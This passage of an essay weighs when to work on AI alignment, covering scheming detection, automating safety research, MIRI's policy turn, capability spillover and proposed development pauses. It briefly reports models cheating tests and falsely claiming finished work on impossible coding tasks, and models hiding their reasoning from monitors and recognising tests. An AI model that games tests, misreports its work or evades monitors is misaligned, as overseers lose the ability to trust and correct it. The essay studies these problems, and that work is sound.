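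Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 50% chance of scheming and that ten studies test for it. A safe system always passes each study, and a scheming system passes half the time. If the studies are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rely on the same false assumption and that any system would therefore pass them. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is then about 9%, more than 90 times as high, even though every experiment was done correctly.

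In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on this, because people may deploy a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment. The argument applies to human researchers too, and it doesn't establish how often agents would make these mistakes. But models show signs of becoming less trustworthy on harder work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts.

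Deciding when to hand the research over to AI models therefore requires testing the models as well as their results. OpenAI's findings on monitoring make this harder. If the models that could do the most research are also getting better at hiding their reasoning, people will have to rely on other evidence, such as a model's internal activity, and someone has to develop methods for interpreting it.

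### Could the human share shrink quickly?

People who expect automation to move fast can point out that forecasts have already been too cautious. Before their experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators what would go wrong, and nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve. The agents resolved all but one of the obstacles they met. In November, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

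The tasks left to people may also be automated. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered new, the winning methods for two failures scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In Petri audits, one worked much better than the usual methods and the other worked worse. Chen and colleagues also suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test, which would automate part of benchmark design. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that if AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could train agents to satisfy them. But they note that their AI reviewers may have been rejecting everything, since the experiment included no good paper to test them on.

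Training agents to satisfy an AI reviewer would also teach them to exploit its blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways around this kind of problem. Researchers could train agents on tasks that people can check, and learn to predict how well the skill transfers to tasks that people can't check. They could also break a difficult judgement into parts that people can assess. Neither method is ready, and developing either one is alignment research. The human share of the work could shrink quickly once someone solves these problems, but letting that happen sooner would be risky.

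The value of a dedicated researcher depends on how much of the work agents can take over. Suppose agents can do a fraction f of every project almost instantly and a person has to do the rest. One person can then complete 1/(1 − f) times as many projects as before, which is five times as many if f is 0.8 and 20 times as many if f is 0.95. Each of the several hundred people in the field becomes more productive as f rises, until agents can do all the work without people. But a fixed amount of research requires fewer researchers, and a newcomer whose main skill is running experiments may have little to add. Someone who starts five years of training now also risks finding that nothing is left for people to judge in 2031. That risk is smaller for a researcher who can already tell a good result from a bad one.

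## Should policy work come first?

Someone who starts training as an alignment researcher today may not finish any research before the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. After about two decades of work on alignment, MIRI concluded that governments must halt the development of such AI because the field will not otherwise have time to solve the technical problem. This is the most serious challenge to the timing claim.

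### Why MIRI turned to policy

In 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained that MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. MIRI had previously put more hope in a technical solution, although technical progress had been slow, because it thought such an agreement would be very hard to reach.

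Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In autumn 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match people at most intellectual tasks, would arrive, and the median answer was nine years. Meanwhile, the public was taking warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

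Bourgon thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work. If governments are not ready to halt AI development, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

By its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and its governance team had helped draft an international treaty. The two had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. MIRI told donors that several members of Congress had found the book valuable, but that it was too early to judge its effect with confidence.

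Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk* magazine, complained that Yudkowsky's conclusions had not changed since 2008 although AI had changed completely. Today's models learn from human writing, which carries human values. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on the type of AI. He thought a system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence would always be far easier to build if it didn't have to care about people, and that developers now understand their systems even less than if they had designed every part. Another participant pointed out that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than the book's, because an unsafe AI might strike a deal with people or have no aims of its own.

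MIRI's strategy requires that alignment will probably be late, though, not that extinction is nearly certain. Many people who are more hopeful about alignment accept that it will probably be late. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How hard a problem is alignment?* compares the effort alignment will take with earlier projects such as the steam engine and the Apollo programme. It guesses that the field has done 10% to 20% of the work and is not on track to finish in time. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and buying time if possible.

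A rough calculation compares faster growth with a pause. Suppose that 15% of the work is done, that progress is proportional to effort, and that the field has always doubled its effort every three years, roughly as the count of technical workers did from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, the remaining work would take about 8.2 years. If effort started doubling every 18 months instead, it would take about 5.4 years. Faster growth would then be worth as much as a pause of nearly three years. This assumes that newcomers are as useful as current workers and that extra people can always speed up the work.

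In 2022, after Yudkowsky and Soares had lost hope in their own research programmes, their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger wrote that trying to solve alignment directly was still the most useful thing the world could be doing, even if it was not the two men's comparative advantage at the time. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, because nobody knew which would work, and much of the field to then move to the most successful. He also thought that nearly everyone working on the problem full time was making unrealistic assumptions, for example that a system's good behaviour will carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do. Bensinger wrote this before MIRI made policy its priority, so he may since have changed his mind. But his distinction between what the world should do and what particular people are best placed to do still holds, and a sensible decision for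 MIRI may be bad advice for a mathematician who has no talent for politics.

One critic of the new strategy feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from doing technical research.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Technical work might even shorten the time MIRI is trying to gain. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful or more profitable, which is called capability spillover. A model that reliably follows instructions is easier to control but also a better product, and its revenue funds the next, more powerful model.

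Researchers often think about this trade-off in terms of differential technological development, a term from a 2002 paper by Bostrom. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes it as the idea that humanity should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. By this standard, alignment research that also advances capabilities seems acceptable as long as it advances alignment more. But nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, and a researcher who enjoys a project or earns a high salary from it will find it easy to believe that it helps alignment more.

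Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that this is roughly how alignment researchers came to play a major part in advancing AI capabilities. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, justified work on it as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks people cannot easily check. Ngo thinks the later steps mostly never came. OpenAI used feedback training to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Some alignment researchers also helped build WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT drew on both projects, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

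DeepMind followed a similar path. Ngo credits Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI, with the company's first real push towards large language models. Irving then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, later said of this work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Christiano denies that feedback training was very important to ChatGPT. He thinks the effect would have been much the same if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good conversations. In reply, Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that evaluators preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had been trained on good examples. Ngo says it had, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions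 only GPT-3. Ngo also passes on an objection from Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, that the small model had probably learned to please those particular evaluators.

Christiano also defended such work by arguing that if researchers held it back, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt when they realised their mistake. This is called an overhang. Ngo objects that people have made similar arguments for speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI. Each time, they assumed that something else would limit progress later, which becomes less plausible with every limit they help to remove.

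The researcher who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied to Ngo, agreeing that the overhang arguments look weak in retrospect and that alignment work had often made AI more commercially valuable. But the researcher argued that almost any real progress on alignment will help to sell AI products, because many of their most visible faults are alignment failures. Evidence that alignment work sped up AI therefore cannot show that it did more harm than good. The work should be judged against the AI that people would otherwise have built, which might have left no readable record of its reasoning, caused far more damage, or been useless for tasks that nobody can score, including help with safety research.

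Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than expected, but he put most of this down to luck and doubted that anyone can reliably say what would have happened otherwise. That doubt weakens his own case too, and he does not claim to be confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. Another participant compared the usual defence to accounting fraud, because researchers assume that the good effects of their work would not have happened without them and that the bad effects would have happened anyway. The leader of the Anthropic team has an obvious stake in the answer, but did say what argument would justify a change of career.

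Even if Ngo is entirely right, his evidence is mainly a reason to choose technical projects more carefully. He wants more research on agent foundations and other basic science, which has not yet helped to build products. His advice also has risks, because a deep theory of intelligence could be very useful to people who want to build more powerful AI. MIRI kept most of its results private because of that risk.

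One good argument for putting policy first is that alignment research can also help developers build more capable systems. Such research is much less dangerous if an enforced limit prevents them from building those systems. An experiment that would be reckless while developers are racing may therefore be useful once they have been made to stop.

### When to do the work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) gives a different reason to postpone research on a particular risk. He argues that we are "nearsighted" about the future, so work done long before a danger arrives is more likely to be misdirected. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may discover that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulating AI research was more important. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific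 research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of similar research done later. He thought recruiting people, acquiring skills and working out better priorities were more valuable early on, because the benefits would last or grow.

When Ord was writing in 2014, experts in one survey gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and he expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on preparation and concentrating on specific risks in the decades after that. That first decade is over, and researchers can now experiment on the kind of model that worries them. His argument, which was mostly a case for waiting, is therefore much weaker now.

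Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, we should prefer doing work earlier and working on risks that might come early, because we do not know when we will face each risk. Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 20, and the value of alignment research grows with the logarithm of the total effort. By the time superintelligence arrives, the field will have done 1,000 person-years of work in the early case and 10,000 in the late one. An extra person-year now adds 1/1,000 in the early case and 1/10,000 in the late case, or 0.00055 on average. If the same person waits ten years, the work comes too late to help in the early case, and the average falls to 0.00005, one-eleventh of the value of working now.

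With these numbers, Ord's tenfold penalty for working too early would almost exactly cancel Cotton-Barratt's advantage. The penalty is likely to be smaller now that suitable models exist, which favours starting now. Any reason to think the early case is more likely than the late one would also favour starting now.

Ord did give one reason to start the research itself early, which he called serial depth. Some research has to be done in sequence, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least certain of this part of his argument. The examples he knew from business suggested that people needed to start at most a couple of years ahead.

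### Steps that more people cannot shorten

Soares believes that parts of alignment need far longer than that. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. But if some of the research also brings AGI two years closer, the four projects will not be finished in time, even if that research completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

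Soares suggests studying how an existing AI system thinks as an example of work that many researchers could divide among themselves. His example of sequential work is developing the right theoretical concepts. In mathematics and physics, he thinks, this has sometimes required a new generation that grew up with a half-finished theory and was young enough to see the problem differently.

His toy model is persuasive partly because AGI arrives just after the research is due to finish. If AGI were 40 years away, losing two years would not matter, and if it were ten years away, the sequential work would be hopeless anyway. Suppose instead AGI is equally likely to arrive anywhere from 10 to 50 years from now. The chance of having at least 25 years is then 62.5%, and losing two years lowers it to 57.5%. If there is an 80% chance that the divisible work gets done in time, the overall chance of success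 without the spillover is 50%. The research that causes the spillover is then worth doing only if it raises that 80% to at least 87%, which is demanding but not impossible.

Commenters also pointed out that building AGI may itself have sequential steps, so safety researchers who contribute only to the work that can be done in parallel might not bring AGI much closer. Others doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. Practical methods might be enough if each generation of aligned AI helped people align the next before anyone built something more dangerous. The Anthropic researcher who answered Ngo has the same plan, which depends on how far people can trust AI systems to do alignment research.

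Soares has another reason to think that alignment needs a lot of time. In his experience, alignment researchers do not "stack". Four times as many would not finish in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer sets off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes, for example, did not help each other. Even if Soares is right, more researchers are valuable as long as they start early enough, because they can try more directions. If each direction takes 30 years and has a 2% chance of success, ten directions give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and a hundred give 87%, though the work still takes 30 years.

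Experiments can also have steps that must happen in order. Suppose researchers want a model that keeps its aims during months of independent work, and they expect to need three rounds of improvement. Each round begins with 40 person-months of design, which people can divide perfectly among themselves. Training the model then takes three months, and observing it takes another five. No one can design the next round before seeing the results of the last.

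| Researchers | Design time per round | Total time for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 36 months |
| 40 | 1 month | 27 months |
| 400 | 3 days | 24.3 months |

Going from 10 researchers to 40 saves nine months, but adding another 360 saves less than three. Even an unlimited number of researchers would need 24 months.

Better tools might achieve more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that the scarcer of two inputs limits productive research effort: people and equipment, or the technology for dividing and coordinating their work. Its example is a robot factory whose engineers have to test each improvement before they can build on it. An accurate enough simulator would let them run the tests in parallel. In the alignment example, a realistic simulation that cut the observation period from five months to one would let 40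 people finish in 15 months. But the simulation wouldn't work if the model could tell it from ordinary use, and current tests have this problem. Solving it may be one of the best uses of people who start now, because it would speed up everyone else's later research.

### How a halt could end

MIRI does not want a permanent halt. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. The agreement he wants would last until people's knowledge had changed drastically, which requires someone to do the research. He also expected regulators to struggle to recognise when it was safe to continue. The halt therefore needs alignment researchers while it lasts, and officials who want to end it will depend on those researchers' judgement.

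Most of these researchers would have to be ready before a halt begins. If it takes four years to train someone to judge whether an alignment method will work, and the halt lasts three, nobody who starts training when it begins will be ready in time to advise on how to end it. A government that expected a short halt would therefore want the field to grow now, while negotiations continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should find ways to make people much more intelligent before attempting alignment. One way would be uploading, which means running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer. The enhanced humans could then solve alignment. Bourgon thought this route was less risky than building AGI and that regulators could more easily tell whether it had succeeded.

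If they are right, neuroscience and genetics need dedicated researchers more urgently than alignment does. But the halt would have to last a very long time. In the discussion of Soares's note, one optimistic estimate was that highly enhanced adults could exist in 30 years, while others who responded to MIRI thought uploading was many decades away. One commenter also feared that even the kindest person, once uploaded and made superintelligent, could accidentally wipe out everyone else over millions of subjective years.

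A supporter of uploading argued that its researchers should begin before a halt so that they would be ready to make full use of it. The argument works if the halt is short or fragile, but not if it lasts indefinitely, because there would then be time to build the field from nothing. The same is true of alignment. Anyone who hopes for a 50-year halt but fears that it will collapse after five years should want some people to work on alignment from the start.

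Others would be content never to build superintelligence. One person who welcomed MIRI's change of strategy wanted to wait at least a century, and probably forever. But no government can bind its successors forever, and better chips and algorithms may make a ban harder to enforce every decade. Under a ban meant to be permanent, a small alignment field would be insurance in case the ban failed.

### What an extra year or two would have to contain

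In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a much shorter delay in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted an extra year or two before AI reached its most dangerous stage, and he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace of progress across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had asked for tools to slow AI development, but Amodei's proposal raises the question of what people would do with the extra time.

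In the example of the model that works alone for months, starting early would help more than having ten times as many researchers. In an extra year, 40 researchers could finish only one of the three rounds. In two extra years, they could finish two rounds and get six months into the third, and even 400 researchers would be about nine days short of finishing it. But if 40 researchers had finished the first round before the delay began, they could complete the other two in 18 months.

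During the delay, researchers would have to work on two problems that make current safety tests unreliable: models can recognise a test, and they can control what they write in their reasoning. Researchers could start on both with existing models, even under a limit on more powerful ones. But they would also have to show that their methods still work on more capable systems, which a strict limit would forbid them to build. An agreement might therefore need to let a few closely supervised groups train somewhat stronger models for this purpose.

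Unless the companies agreed early about what evidence would justify speeding up again, the delay would end when the date arrived or one of them lost patience, whatever the researchers had found. The outside evaluators could help judge the evidence, but only if they knew enough about alignment to challenge the companies' own staff.

The agreement would also have to restrict what developers do during the delay. If it delayed only the release of new models, companies could keep improving them internally and have far more capable models ready at the end. If it limited only large training runs, they could spend two years finding more efficient methods and then use them all at once. In either case, safety researchers would face a harder problem after the delay than the one they had been working on.

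Amodei and MIRI both want more time, but the amounts they ask for make sense under very different views of the problem. An extra year or two would be useful if alignment mostly needs a few more rounds of experiments. It would be almost useless if alignment depends on projects that take 25 years, and then only a halt lasting decades would be enough. Nobody knows which view is right. A short delay could help researchers find out, because they would see whether methods that fixed one model still worked on the next, or whether each more capable model failed in a new way. Only people who already knew how to do the work could run those experiments in so little time.
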